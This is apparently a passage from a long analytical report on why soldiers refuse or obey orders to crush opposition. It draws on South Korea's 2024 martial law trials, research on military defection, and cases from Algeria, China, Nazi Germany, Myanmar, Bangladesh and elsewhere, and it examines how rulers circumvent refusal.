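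Yoon received a life sentence in February 2026 for leading an insurrection. Prosecutors asked the appeal court for the death penalty, as they had at the trial, and the judges will rule on 26 January 2027, according to 박 (2026), *'내란 우두머리' 윤석열, 내년 1월 26일 항소심 선고*. The findings about who did what could still change until the appeals end.

### General Kwak's nine years

Kwak Jong-keun commanded the special forces at the Assembly. Three days after martial law was declared, he said publicly that he had received an order to drag members out, had judged it illegal and hadn't passed it on. He later testified that President Yoon had phoned him to say that the members hadn't yet reached a quorum, and to demand that troops break down the door and pull people out. His testimony helped remove Yoon from office.

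Other officers remember it differently. Lee Sang-hyun told a parliamentary hearing that Kwak had phoned him with the president's order to break down the doors. Kwak says some of the confusion arose because a microphone was on while he discussed Yoon's instructions in his command room, so subordinate units heard them. The court found that he had played the most active part in trying to block the vote.

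Both accounts may be partly true. A general can decide that an order is illegal and still discuss it aloud, ask what might be possible and keep his troops in the building. His brigade commanders then have to guess what he wants, and Lee Sang-hyun guessed that Kwak wanted the doors broken. Kwak no longer contests the charges. At his final hearing he said it pained him to see subordinates suffer for his "foolish orders", according to CNA's *South Korea ex-commanders jailed up to 18 years over martial law*.

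The judges reduced Kwak's sentence because he had confessed early and kept to his story, and because the special prosecution law required a reduction for defendants who help to uncover the facts. They did not reduce it for refusing. Such a reduction lowers L, the penalty for having obeyed, which makes obeying slightly more attractive to an officer who expects to be able to confess later. It also gives an officer who has already obeyed less need for the power grab to succeed. The second effect probably matters more, because Kwak's evidence was so damaging to Yoon.

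### The soldiers below them

Prosecutors concentrated on people who had given orders. Under South Korean criminal law, the leader of an insurrection faces death or life imprisonment, people with important duties in it face at least five years in prison, and people who merely went along face up to five years. Many lower-ranking soldiers still went through investigations, and the judges in September counted their distress against the generals who had sent them. The judges in August said that soldiers deployed regardless of their wishes now carried the stigma of having joined an insurrection, according to OhmyNews' *유튜브서 법치 저항" 김현태 징역 12년 구속... 다른 지휘관도 중형*.

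In August the court acquitted the colonel who had obeyed orders to lead the intelligence officers into the election commission, because prosecutors hadn't proved he knew that the aim was to paralyse it. It also acquitted the general who had organised investigators for the arrest teams, for much the same reason. The state treated reluctant officers inconsistently. The government decorated Cho Sung-hyun, Kim Hyung-ki and Kim Moon-sang in 2025, but the counterintelligence colonel who had objected and delayed had to sue to get his suspension cancelled.

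### Crowds, cameras and bad planning

When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon in April 2025, it said the Assembly had been able to vote quickly because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their duties passively. The trial court gave much the same explanation in September 2026 for why Lee Jin-woo's troops hadn't used direct force. Yoon's successor, Lee Jae-myung, credited ordinary citizens in his anniversary speech, according to The Korea Times' *Lee vows sweeping social reforms, eradication of injustices on martial law anniv* (2026). Kim Yong-hyun told his commanders as he stood them down that they had faced too many people.

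The crowd and the barricades are only part of the explanation. Park You-soo thought that trained, armed soldiers could easily have overpowered the staff. Furniture and people holding on to soldiers stopped the 707th only because the unit wasn't prepared to hurt anyone. With the crowd there, soldiers who might have pushed a few staff aside had to consider hurting hundreds of people on live television.

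Some of the soldiers who held back may have been following orders, since Lee had told his men to go unarmed and Park An-su had refused permission for tasers. Nobody knows what they would have done if the generals had told them to fire. According to the indictment, Yoon told Lee that troops could shoot if necessary to get into the Assembly, but there is no sign that such an order reached the soldiers inside.

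Planning was poor. The interior minister, Lee Sang-min, passed on an order to cut power and water to five media outlets. The appeal judges, who sentenced him to nine years in prison, said nobody carried it out because the declaration came later than planned and the vote earlier than expected (윤 and 박, *‘언론사 단전·단수’ 이상민 2심서 징역 9년… 1심보다 2년 늘어*). If the order had been carried out, fewer people would have known to come to the Assembly, and officers would have found it harder to see that other units were hesitating.

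Secrecy helped Yoon get troops moving, since few officers could object in advance to a plan they hadn't heard about. It also meant that the troops arrived unprepared. Kim Hyun-tae said he had looked up the Assembly's layout on a navigation app. Some of the special forces thought they were leaving on a mission against North Korea, but found civil servants at the Assembly.

In December 2026 an appeal court sentenced Yoon to 23 years after finding that he and Kim Yong-hyun had sent drones over Pyongyang in autumn 2024 to provoke North Korea. According to OhmyNews' *'북한 도발 유도' 징역 23년, 윤석열 웃으며 "고생했다"*, the judges said that they wanted an emergency they could cite to persuade the public and get the military to follow. They had gone ahead although the Joint Chiefs of Staff advised caution. North Korea didn't retaliate, and on 3 December 2024 any soldier could see that the country was at peace. If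 it had retaliated, the officers who stalled would have had a far harder decision.

Memories of the last period of martial law probably mattered too. In May 1980, paratroopers of the Special Warfare Command killed well over a hundred civilians in Gwangju. Chun Doo-hwan, the general behind the crackdown, ruled until 1988, but a court convicted him of insurrection in 1996. South Korean officers therefore knew that they could be prosecuted for helping a power grab even if it succeeded. More than 13 million people had also seen a film about Chun's 1979 coup a year before Yoon's speech. These are good reasons to expect restraint, but nobody has measured how many soldiers were thinking of Gwangju.

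The Assembly also acted quickly, voting 155 minutes after the declaration and about 75 minutes after the helicopters landed. If Kim Moon-sang had let the helicopters through at once, the 707th would have landed soon after 11 p.m., when the police were still letting members through the gates and few had reached the chamber. His delay may have decided the outcome, but he caused it by following the rules for a no-fly zone, not by refusing an unlawful order.

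### The same oath on both sides

South Korean officers swear loyalty to the state and the people and promise to observe the constitution. Cho Sung-hyun and Kim Hyun-tae had both taken that oath, so the oath can't explain why one stopped his troops at a bridge and the other broke windows. It may still have made refusal more common, and Kim Hyung-ki's words in court closely resemble it. The effect of training is even harder to judge. Parliament made teaching about the constitution compulsory for troops only in 2026, and nobody appears to have compared what the units that stalled and the units that went in had learned.

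The law favoured obedience. Courts had held since the 1980s that nobody has to obey a clearly illegal order, but a soldier would have had to know the case law. The military criminal code punishes disobedience of a "legitimate" order with up to three years in prison in ordinary times and one to seven years in an area under martial law, so Yoon's declaration itself raised the apparent penalty for refusing. Several officers stalled anyway, which shows that a statutory right to refuse isn't always necessary. Such a right might still have helped a general like Park An-su, who said he feared an insubordination charge.

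The presidential guards are the closest thing to a controlled comparison. On 3 January 2025, about 200 guards and soldiers blocked investigators who came to Yoon's residence with an arrest warrant. The security service's own legal officer had repeatedly told its leaders that they had no grounds for this, according to 경향신문's *‘윤석열 체포 방해’ 경호처 전 간부들도 1심 실형*. A court later sentenced the service's chief, Park Jong-joon, to four years in prison and said he should have refused Yoon's instruction, according to OhmyNews' *'윤석열 체포방해' 박종준 전 경호처장 징역 4년 법정구속*.

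Before returning on 15 January with far more police, investigators publicly promised leniency to guards who stood aside and warned the others that they could lose their jobs and pensions. This time, most of the guards let them pass. Nobody can separate the effect of those messages from that of the larger police force. But the guards had the same oath, training and legal duties during both attempts, so something else must have changed their behaviour, most likely what they thought would happen to them.

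## What other crises show about who refuses

South Korea's officers had to decide whether to obey in a country at peace, with a parliament that could still meet and a president whose plan was failing on live television. Forces elsewhere have faced that decision in worse conditions, usually when a ruler ordered them to put down mass protests. This has happened often enough for political scientists to count the outcomes.

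### Do defections cause victories?

Chenoweth and Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008) uses data on all known major resistance campaigns, violent and nonviolent, between 1900 and 2006. Grewal's *Military Repression and Restraint in Algeria* (2023) cites their 2011 book for the finding that major defections in the security forces make a mass uprising 60 percent more likely to succeed. If that is a relative increase, it would raise a 40 percent chance of success to about 64 percent. In this research, "defection" also covers a large-scale failure to carry out orders, so it includes much of what this report calls refusal.

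The figure doesn't show how many uprisings the soldiers decided, because soldiers can see the crowds too and may defect when a campaign already looks likely to win. Suppose there are 200 campaigns, half strong and half weak, in which soldiers' behaviour makes no difference. If strong campaigns win 70 percent of the time and see defections 70 percent of the time, and both figures are 20 percent for weak ones, campaigns with defections will still tend to win more often than those without.

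| | Campaigns with defections | Of these, won | Campaigns without defections | Of these, won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 70 | 49 | 30 | 21 |
| Weak | 20 | 4 | 80 | 16 |
| All | 90 | 53 (59%) | 110 | 37 (34%) |

In my example, campaigns with defections look about 75 percent more likely to win, even though I assumed that defections have no effect. Real defections surely have some effect, but some of the 60 percent must come from soldiers who saw which side was winning. According to Peace Science Digest's *Does Security Force Fragmentation Make Defections More or Less Likely?*, the political scientist Christoph Dworschak argued in 2020 that forces "bandwagon" with the side they expect to win, and that how a state divides its forces matters because it affects which side they expect that to be.

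Researchers also disagree about whether peaceful protest causes defections. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025), in *Disaggregating Defection*, call the evidence "limited and mixed" and attribute this partly to measures that combine different kinds of disloyalty. If a dataset records a battalion staying in its barracks and a battalion storming the palace as the same event, researchers can't use it to tell what caused either.

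### What Algerian soldiers expected of each other

In February 2019 Algerians began protesting every Friday against a fifth term for their president, Abdelaziz Bouteflika, whom a stroke had left almost fully paralysed. The army had killed hundreds when it crushed riots in 1988, and in 1992 it cancelled an election, which started a civil war that killed over 200,000 people. This time the army's chief of staff called for Bouteflika to go, and the president resigned on 2 April. The protests continued for another year, and soldiers never fired on the protesters.

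Grewal surveyed soldiers while this was happening. He recruited people through Facebook advertisements for "an academic survey about Algerian politics", and 3,993 of those who completed it said they had military experience. To screen out impostors, he asked whether a sergeant or a corporal ranks higher, and he dropped anyone whose answers were inconsistent, such as people too young for their claimed rank. That left 2,235, about a third of them still serving.

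He asked whether the military would agree or refuse if ordered to repress the protesters. About 74 percent expected it to refuse and 10.5 percent to agree. He asked about "the military" because respondents would have taken a risk by answering a question about their own conduct, and because soldiers act partly on what they expect other soldiers to do. The answers are therefore better evidence of what officers expected from their colleagues than of what they themselves thought was right.

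| What differed between respondents | Effect on expecting restraint |
|---|---|
| Saw the protests as completely nonviolent | About 10 points higher; about 35 among senior officers |
| Read a reminder of the chant "the army and the people are brothers" | About 10 points higher among conscripts, 8 lower among volunteers |
| Read that the opposition wanted democratic control of the army | Lower, but only among officers |
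| Read that Russia, the main arms supplier, was concerned about the protests | About 7 points lower |
| Read that the United Nations supported the protests | None |
| Opposed the 1992 coup | About 5 points higher |

Grewal tested the four reminders in an experiment, randomly assigning 1,659 respondents to read one of them or nothing. The other two rows show only correlations, and an officer who wants a crowd crushed may also be quicker to call it violent. The 35-point figure is especially uncertain because the sample had 70 senior officers, and if they saw the protests as the other respondents did, only about ten of them thought there had been any violence.

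In *Algeria's Uprising*, an earlier report on the same project, Grewal, Kilavuz and Kubinec (2019) also found a difference by rank. Soldiers and junior officers strongly supported the protests, while senior officers were much more critical. We would expect this if the generals had more to lose. Algeria's officers had profited from oil money and illicit business under Bouteflika, and the call for democratic control directly threatened those profits.

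Commanders' interests also help to explain why armies responded differently to the Arab uprisings of 2011. Grewal groups the armies by how the ruler had protected himself against coups. The rulers of Syria and Bahrain had filled their armies with members of their own religious community, and those armies largely stayed loyal when members of another community protested. Tunisia's president had neglected his army and relied on other forces, and the army abandoned him. Where a ruler had bought the generals' support with money and influence, as in Egypt and Algeria, the army might defend him or abandon him. Kingma Neu (2021) found a related pattern in campaigns against authoritarian governments from 1950 to 2011. Dictators who took personal control of the security forces, or moved power to civilians, were more likely to have a disloyal military.

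Egypt's army held back in 2011, when protesters chanted that the army and the people were one hand and Washington, which paid for much of the army's equipment, urged restraint. In 2013, after a year under an elected Islamist president, the army removed him and backed a crackdown in which the security forces killed more than 800 people in a single day in Cairo. The officers' oath and training hadn't changed in between, but they had learned what they could lose under a new government.

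### Conscripts and the people in the crowd

Soldiers are less likely to shoot at a crowd that might include their relatives. In Tunisia, according to the German site ffm-online, another of Grewal's surveys found that officers from the poor interior, where many protests begin, were almost twice as likely to side with protesters as officers from the coast. Conscripts come from the general population and soon return to it, so a conscript army would seem harder to use against that population.

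Algerians expected less repression and said they were more willing to protest when reminded in an online experiment that their army consists largely of conscripts (Cebul and Grewal 2022, *Military Conscription and Nonviolent Resistance*). In the same paper's cross-country data from 1945 to 2013, conscription was associated with roughly double the likelihood that a nonviolent campaign would begin in a given year, and with more defections.

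But the experiment measured what civilians expected of soldiers, and those expectations may have been wrong. In *Divided loyalty*, Margulies and Johnson (2025) looked at more than 36,000 days of protest in 168 countries between 1997 and 2015 and recorded whether soldiers appeared and what they did. They found no evidence that conscript armies were less likely to use violence. Governments with conscripts were more likely to send soldiers against protesters, which would be surprising if rulers feared that conscripts would refuse.

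The two studies can both be right. Most days of protest draw small crowds, and soldiers can disperse a few hundred people without asking themselves which side they are on. Family ties may matter mainly when crowds are enormous, and conscription may help produce such crowds by making people less afraid to join. The belief that conscripts won't shoot could then come true even if conscripts are no less willing to shoot than other soldiers.

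### The general who stayed behind

Deng Xiaoping, China's paramount leader, decided on 17 May 1989 to impose martial law on the protesters in Beijing. The next afternoon Major General Xu Qinxian, commander of the elite 38th Group Army, left a Beijing hospital, where he had just passed a kidney stone, to receive his orders. They were to bring 15,000 troops into the city by 20 May, with weapons, ammunition and 200 to 300 armoured vehicles.

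People knew about Xu's refusal mostly from rumour until November 2025, when six hours of footage from his secret 1990 court-martial appeared online. Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025) gives an English transcript. Xu told the court that he had asked what "other weapons" meant and learned that they were heavy machine guns. He had then said that the protests were a political matter, the police should be enough, and any field troops should stay in the suburbs as a deterrent. He argued that in a battle the lines are clear, but that here "good people and bad people are mixed together". He admitted saying that whoever carried out the task might become "a sinner of history".

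It is less clear whether Xu also thought the order was unlawful. Witnesses said he had insisted that the state, not the Party, should issue such an order. Xu denied this and said he had suggested that the top Party and government bodies discuss it, and that the National People's Congress, China's legislature, could do so too, because the army was part of the state. Torigian (2026), in *Obedience, Ambiguity, and Punishment*, thinks Xu probably did mention the Congress, but doubts that a general of his background would have questioned the Party's command of the army. Xu also conceded that he had said a written order would be better, explaining that he had a bad memory.

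His refusal was very limited in practice. When his superiors insisted that he pass the order on, he telephoned it to his army's political commissar, adding that he disagreed with it and couldn't command the operation himself. He told the judges that the unit should carry out the order resolutely, but that he was unwilling to take part as an individual. The next day his colleagues persuaded him to change his mind, and he began giving instructions for the deployment. By then Yang Shangkun, who handled military affairs for Deng, had already decided to remove him.

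The 38th went without Xu. Residents blocked its way into the centre on 20 May, but it returned on the night of 3 June and did much of the killing on the avenue west of Tiananmen Square. The historian Wu Renhua, interviewed in Cao (2016), *The Historian of the Tiananmen Movement and the June Fourth Massacre*, matched code numbers in official propaganda with veterans' posts on internet forums to estimate that the whole operation involved about 200,000 troops, from 14 of China's 24 group armies and several other formations. Xu's withdrawal removed one general from that force. He served five years in prison, according to Radio Free Asia's *Former PLA Military Driver Recalls 38th Army Commander's Massacre Rebellion*.

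At the trial, the prosecutor's evidence of harm consisted of foreign news reports about the refusal and leaflets from the square that called Xu a hero of democracy. Torigian thinks Yang needed to make an example of him, partly in case he wavered again at a worse moment. The authorities, then, feared that other officers would hear about him. Xu had voiced his objection only in a meeting. Word of it still got out, but by then he no longer commanded anyone.

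### Men who said they were too weak

Some people refuse far worse orders without serious consequences. In July 1942 Major Wilhelm Trapp, who commanded a German police battalion in occupied Poland, told his men that they had to shoot the Jewish women, children and old people of the village of Józefów. He then offered to excuse any of the older men who didn't feel up to it. According to the historian Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992), about a dozen out of nearly 500 stepped forward. More dropped out once the shooting started, and Browning estimates that between 10 and 20 percent of those assigned to the firing squads got out of it. The rest killed about 1,500 people that day.

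Fear of punishment can't explain why so few accepted the offer, since Trapp had just removed the punishment. One lieutenant, Heinz Buchmann, told his superiors that he wouldn't take part in shooting defenceless women and children. They gave him other duties, and he later got the transfer home he had asked for. In a 1988 article, the historian David Kitterman examined 85 documented cases of Germans who refused to execute civilians or prisoners. More than half suffered no consequences, and he found nobody who had been killed for refusing. Wartime records are patchy, but defence lawyers after the war had every reason to look for a man the regime had shot for refusing, and they couldn't find one.

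The men at Józefów seem to have worried more about each other. Stepping out meant leaving comrades to do more of the killing, and it looked cowardly. Browning notes that most of those who refused said they were too weak to kill, and hardly any said the killing was wrong. This excuse protected them, but it also let the others think of themselves as tough. The battalion went on to shoot at least 38,000 Jews.

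Klaus Hornig, a police lieutenant with legal training, refused to shoot Soviet prisoners and also told his men that the military penal code allowed them to refuse criminal orders. An SS court prosecuted him for undermining his men's will to fight, and he ended up in Buchenwald. As in Xu's case, the authorities could tolerate one man's refusal much more easily than a refusal that might spread.

### From Myanmar to Iran

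After Myanmar's army overthrew the elected government in February 2021, police and soldiers began to desert. Tha Peng, a police lance corporal, was one of the first to speak publicly. He told Reuters that his superiors had ordered him to fire on protesters with a submachine gun until they were dead. He said police rules called for rubber bullets, or shots below the knee. He and six colleagues refused, and he fled to India. Opposition groups helped others leave and counted around 10,000 defectors in the first couple of years, mostly police.

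The soldiers and police who defected after Myanmar's 2021 coup left one at a time, often with their families, across a border or into rebel territory. Each departure removed somebody who might have refused the next order from inside. No large unit changed sides as a whole in the first years. Grewal attributes this to the protesters' threat to the army's political role and wealth, which meant that fraternising with soldiers won over some individuals while most of the force kept shooting. The losses hurt the army, and in 2024 the junta began conscripting young people to replace them, but it was still in power when its own party won the elections it staged in the winter of 2025–26.

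In Bangladesh the army's refusal came all at once and from the top. In July 2024 student protests over government job quotas grew into a revolt against the prime minister, Sheikh Hasina. In a recording that the BBC later verified, she said she had authorised the use of lethal weapons. The UN human rights office estimated that as many as 1,400 people died, most of them shot by the security forces, with the police heavily involved. Hasina had sent in the army to enforce a curfew. On 3 August junior officers told the army chief, General Waker-uz-Zaman, that they didn't want to fire on civilians. The following night, Reuters reported, he and his generals decided that troops would not shoot to enforce the curfew, and he told Hasina's office. She fled the next day as huge crowds walked into Dhaka. Police in some districts were still killing people.

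Waker was related to Hasina by marriage, and she had appointed him only six weeks earlier, so he was hardly an opponent. But he had good reason to think that many of his officers would disobey an order to fire, which made refusing the safer course for him. Money may have mattered too. Bangladesh is among the largest suppliers of UN peacekeepers, and its soldiers earn far more on those missions than at home. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, said in 2025 that his office had warned the army that joining the repression could end its part in peacekeeping. The army denied receiving any such warning from him.

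Madagascar's crisis began in September 2025, when young people protested against water and power cuts. The gendarmes and police carried out most of the repression, and the UN counted at least 22 deaths. On 11 October members of CAPSAT, an army unit that handles personnel and logistics, urged the rest of the forces to refuse orders to shoot, and escorted the protesters into the capital's main square. President Andry Rajoelina left the country. On 14 October one of CAPSAT's officers, Colonel Michael Randrianirina, announced that the military was taking power, and he became president that week. The same unit had mutinied in 2009 and helped bring Rajoelina to office.

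Madagascar's soldiers had a good reason not to shoot, and what they did with their refusal was a power grab.

Iran's security forces obeyed orders during the protests over the currency's collapse that spread across the country at the end of December 2025. On 8 and 9 January 2026 they fired into crowds in many cities, and press reports citing Iranian officials described orders to shoot to kill. The government put the death toll at just over 3,100, and human rights groups counted thousands more. No large unit is known to have changed sides. The Revolutionary Guards exist to protect the Islamic Republic and own a large part of the country's economy, and the protesters were calling for the republic's end. The authorities had also cut off the internet, so police in one city had little way of learning whether police in another had refused to fire.

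### What teaching could still change

Belief that an order is illegal doesn't stand out as a cause of refusal in most of these crises. Tha Peng cited police rules, Hornig cited the penal code, and Xu cited a 1980 Party document that excused members from carrying out decisions that would "immediately cause serious consequences". But the Algerian survey didn't test the role of law, and Bangladesh's junior officers seem to have objected to killing their own people whether or not it was legal. Legality stands out less partly because most of the evidence comes from dictatorships, whose courts would never have ruled for the soldier. It came up constantly in South Korea, where courts would.

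Grievances over pay and promotion can also lead soldiers to disobey, but nobody would want to teach them. In 1973 Portugal's dictatorship changed its promotion rules in a way that let officers who had come in as conscripts overtake career captains. The captains began meeting to complain, and the following April they overthrew the government. But the men who refused to fire that day were a lieutenant and a corporal, not the aggrieved captains. A brigadier loyal to the regime ordered the lieutenant, Fernando Sottomayor, to open fire on the rebels' column in Lisbon, and had him arrested when he wouldn't. The brigadier then gave the order to the corporal, José Alves Costa, who shut himself inside his tank. Resentment explains fairly well why some officers rebel, but it is a much weaker explanation for why other soldiers decline to stop them.

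Courses can't do much about the other causes directly. A ministry can affect soldiers' ties to the crowd by recruiting from every region, but a course can't create those ties. Generals' interests depend on what they own and who pays them. Training abroad may not help either. The 72 people in Grewal's sample who had trained in Western countries were more supportive of repression than the rest, although the group is too small to prove much.

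Norms therefore have a modest role, but in a force that is already divided, a modest shift can be enough to change the outcome, as in the model of ten units. A course that made each unit ten percentage points more likely to refuse, about the size of the larger effects in the Algerian survey, would probably change little among Iran's Guards but could matter a lot in an army like Bangladesh's. Junior officers' norms can also have an effect without any junior officer disobeying, as when Waker acted on what he expected of his subordinates before giving them the order.

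Teaching could probably do most to change how people refuse. Xu asked his superiors to leave him out, the policemen at Józefów said they weren't up to it, and Myanmar's deserters slipped away. Each avoided or reduced his own part in the killing, but other people continued it. Soldiers can learn to say that an order is unlawful, to say so to the people next to them, and to stay in their posts afterward. They would also need to learn that refusing to shoot for a president gives nobody the right to replace him, a principle CAPSAT's officers ignored.

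## How rulers get round refusal

A ruler who expects some soldiers to refuse an order can give it to others. Suppose he has 40 units that could close parliament, plans to send ten of them, and needs seven to obey. If he picks the ten at random, his chances depend heavily on how many of the 40 would refuse, but if he knows which ones would obey, he can succeed even if 33 would refuse.

| Units that would refuse, out of 40 | Chance of success if he picks blindly | Chance if he knows who would obey |
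|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 100% |
| 20 | 14% | 100% |
| 30 | Under 0.1% | 100% |
| 34 | 0% | 0% |

Suppose a ruler has 40 units, needs seven to carry out an order, and knows which ones would refuse. If half would refuse, he can still choose from the other 20. A training programme that led ten more units to refuse would be very successful, but he would still have ten to send. He fails only if at least 34 would refuse, leaving him six or fewer.

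Real rulers know less than this, but a ruler still succeeds about 88 percent of the time if each unit he picks has an 80 percent chance of being willing to obey. Raising the average willingness to refuse therefore does little to stop him unless the units he would pick also become more willing to refuse.

### Sending somebody else

In June 1962 workers in the Soviet city of Novocherkassk marched on the local Party headquarters to protest against higher food prices and lower pay. General Matvei Shaposhnikov, whose tanks held a bridge on their route, refused an order to attack them, and the marchers climbed past the tanks. But interior ministry troops in the main square opened fire and killed 26 people, by the official count.

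Rulers can usually learn who would obey from less dramatic evidence, such as which units cleared the last demonstration without complaint, which commanders owe them their posts, and who has been asking awkward legal questions. President Yoon of South Korea had sounded out his generals, but he seems to have known very little about the colonels who stalled.

Relying on selected units carries risks for a ruler. The fewer units he trusts, the more he has to ask of each one. Their commanders will notice and can demand money, posts or protection, and if one of them hesitates, he has few replacements. The units he left out still have their weapons, and their officers may wonder why he didn't call them.

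### Officers with nowhere else to go

A ruler also needs people to do the worst work, often for years. Scharpf and Gläßel (2019), in *Why Underachievers Dominate Secret Police Organizations*, conclude that many who take it on are driven by worry about their jobs rather than by sadism, fanaticism or coercion.

Armies and police forces have many junior posts and few senior ones. Under an "up or out" rule, an officer who keeps missing promotion must eventually retire. Early results, such as academy marks, weigh heavily on who rises, so a weak cadet may learn fairly soon that he won't rise far. Secret police work offers him a way up. Stronger officers avoid it because spying on people and torturing them is distressing and shameful, so he has less competition. Doing the work zealously also shows the regime that it can rely on him.

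Scharpf and Gläßel tested this on all 4,287 officers who served in Argentina between 1975 and 1983, mostly under a military dictatorship. They matched the officers' records with a list of people who had worked in Intelligence Battalion 601, the unit that directed the surveillance, detention and disappearance of thousands of Argentines. Officers who had done badly early on, and so faced discharge, were more likely to have worked in the battalion. Argentina was a good test case because it had no religious or ethnic divide that the generals could have used to decide whom to trust.

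The records can't show whether an officer volunteered or a superior chose him. Rulers also have reasons to prefer weak officers. Scharpf and Gläßel cite theorists who argue that clever subordinates might depose a dictator, or stay out of a crisis because any successor would need them too. They also quote a Greek military policeman on his force's recruiting: "We don't want clever people. We want mediocrities."

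In the officer's formula, a stalled career works like a higher P, and lessons about unlawful orders don't improve career prospects. Two officers with the same conscience, oath and training may therefore answer the same order differently if one's career has stalled.

According to the University of Copenhagen (2026), the two researchers found in their 2026 book that fear of a stalled career also leads officers to overthrow dictators. They argue that promotion on merit does not prevent this, since a strict performance system pushes those who lose out towards extreme choices.

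They have also written about the United States. They argue that a leader who wants a loyal security service builds a "second ladder", a well-funded service that is easy to enter and rarely punishes misconduct. According to the Hertie School in Berlin, they think the Trump administration appears to meet these conditions but call the president's intentions unclear. That caution is sensible, because a government that only wanted to hire many officers quickly would also lower its entry standards.

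### Loyal promotions

Promoting loyal officers and removing doubtful ones saves a ruler from having to guess later who will obey. Iraq's constitution requires parliament to approve the appointment of division commanders. Nouri al-Maliki, prime minister from 2006 to 2014, avoided this by appointing many division commanders in an "acting" capacity, and he preferred men loyal to him. In June 2014 a much smaller force of Islamic State fighters attacked Mosul, and the Iraqi divisions there collapsed, some of them after their commanders had left. Corruption had also weakened the army, but commanders who hold their posts through loyalty have less reason to worry about how well their troops would fight.

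Outsiders often can't tell a purge from ordinary management. Baturo and Olar (2026), in *Reshuffles or Dismissals?*, describe dictators as managers who routinely promote, demote and shuffle their subordinates, sometimes for mundane reasons. The same difficulty arises in democracies. Hegseth's critics saw his removal of more than two dozen generals and admirals as a search for loyalty, while his defenders saw a new secretary choosing his team. A list of names won't settle that argument, but knowing what each officer had recently objected to would help.

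### A second army

Many rulers keep armed forces outside the regular military, such as a presidential guard, a militarised police or a militia. Political scientists call this counterbalancing. In *Preventing Coups d'état*, De Bruin (2018) used new data on states' security forces over time and sixteen case studies, and found that coup attempts were less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalanced. She found that this was mainly because some soldiers had a reason to resist the coup, rather than because the parallel forces made it harder for plotters to coordinate.

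This fits Singh's account of coups, since a guard regiment that is still shooting contradicts the plotters' broadcast. Its commander has good reason to keep shooting, because he will probably lose his post, and perhaps his regiment, if the plotters win.

De Bruin studied coups against rulers, but her finding probably also applies to rulers who stage their own power grab. A force that owes its budget and existence to the president has a reason to obey him after the army has refused. It can also make officers considering resistance expect a fight.

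Parallel forces annoy the army. In *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), which draws on a dataset covering 100 countries, De Bruin reports that this resentment can provoke new coup attempts, even as coups become less likely to succeed. A reviewer for PRIO, the peace research institute in Oslo, said his own work had left him unimpressed with counterbalancing the army with such forces as a way to prevent coups. He also wanted to see whether her results would hold under different measures of counterbalancing.

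A force strong enough to protect a ruler from his army can also help the army remove him, as happened in Sudan. Omar al-Bashir turned militias that had fought for him in Darfur into the Rapid Support Forces, partly to protect himself from his own army. In April 2019, after months of protests, their commander, Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, joined the generals who removed Bashir. Four years later Dagalo's force and the army went to war with each other.

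### Foreigners, and soldiers who don't know where they are going

Rulers can get round refusal by using foreigners, who have no relatives in the crowd. Bahrain's Sunni monarchy had for years recruited Sunni foreigners into its police. When a mostly Shia protest movement filled the centre of the capital in 2011, it also asked its neighbours for help. On 14 March about 1,000 Saudi soldiers and 500 police from the United Arab Emirates arrived. Two days later Bahraini forces cleared the protest camp.

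An independent commission later found no evidence that the visiting troops had abused anyone. They mostly guarded installations, which freed local forces for the crackdown, so they helped without having to do anything a conscientious soldier would refuse. But the king then owed his throne in part to Saudi Arabia. Inviting foreign troops would probably harm an elected president more, because his opponents could claim to be the patriots, and many of his own soldiers would agree with them.

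A plotter can also use his own troops and lie to them. When part of the Turkish army tried to overthrow the government on 15 July 2016, many of the conscripts and cadets it sent out later said their officers had told them they were going on an exercise or responding to a terrorist attack. Soldiers can't refuse an order as unlawful if they don't know its real purpose, and by the time they find out, they may already be armed and facing an angry crowd.

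Deceiving troops about their mission mostly works until they arrive. On the night of the attempted coup in Turkey in July 2016, President Erdoğan appeared on television by video call and asked people to go out into the streets. The soldiers on the Bosphorus bridge surrendered the next morning, but some had already fired on civilians. Turkish courts later gave some of the cadets involved life sentences, so soldiers have reason to be wary when an officer is vague about where they are going.

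### Lawyers who don't object

A lawyer's approval can make an order look lawful whether or not it is, as with the Justice Department's opinion on the 2025 boat strikes. A ruler therefore gains from choosing the lawyer.

In February 2025 Hegseth announced that he was replacing the top uniformed lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force. He said he didn't want them to be "roadblocks" to the commander in chief's orders. He had long complained that over-cautious lawyers endangered soldiers by restricting when they could fire, and a defense secretary may reasonably want advisers who share his view of the job. Critics replied that a legal adviser has to object when an order is illegal.

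Federal law forbids anyone in the Defense Department to interfere with military lawyers' independent legal advice, but the lawyers are still easy to replace. A colonel who advises a brigade and has seen what happened to the people at the top of her profession may write a more agreeable memo even though nobody has interfered with her advice.

Legal cover carries little risk for a ruler at first, but it creates a written record. If the power grab fails, a lawyer who signed an absurd opinion has to defend it. To get the signature, the ruler also has to tell at least one more person what he is planning.

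### Making an example

A ruler gains most by stopping the first few people who refuse, because others may follow them. The ruler can remove a doubtful commander before his doubts spread to his troops, as China's leaders did with Xu Qinxian, or punish him in front of the troops.

In 2011, Syria's government used terror to keep soldiers from refusing orders. Soldiers who had fled told Human Rights Watch that officers had threatened to kill anyone who refused to fire on protesters, and some said they had seen such killings. This kept many units shooting. But soldiers who would be killed for refusing had little reason to stay and refuse, so thousands deserted. This was worse for the government than refusal, because deserters took what they knew and sometimes their weapons, and by that summer some had formed the Free Syrian Army.

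### The video telling troops they could refuse

Governments can also act before anyone refuses an order, by targeting people who encourage refusal. Americans disagree about whether their government did this after November 2025, when six Democratic members of Congress who had served in the military or in intelligence released a video addressed to troops and intelligence officers. Senators Elissa Slotkin and Mark Kelly and Representatives Jason Crow, Chris Deluzio, Maggie Goodlander and Chrissy Houlahan said that threats to the Constitution were coming "from right here at home" and urged their audience to "refuse illegal orders" (Cole 2026, *Judge says Pete Hegseth is unlawfully retaliating against Sen. Mark Kelly*).

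They didn't say which orders they meant. The armed forces were attacking alleged drug boats at the time, and the president had sent National Guard troops to several cities run by Democrats. The commander of US Southern Command and allies including Britain had questioned whether the boat strikes were legal (Cole 2026, *Appeals court appears poised to reject Hegseth’s bid to punish Mark Kelly*).

Trump called the video "seditious behavior" punishable by death. Bowden reports in *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s plan to punish Mark Kelly* that he also posted about hanging the lawmakers. His press secretary then said Trump did not want to execute members of Congress. Many Republicans dismissed the idea that he had given an unlawful order or ever would.

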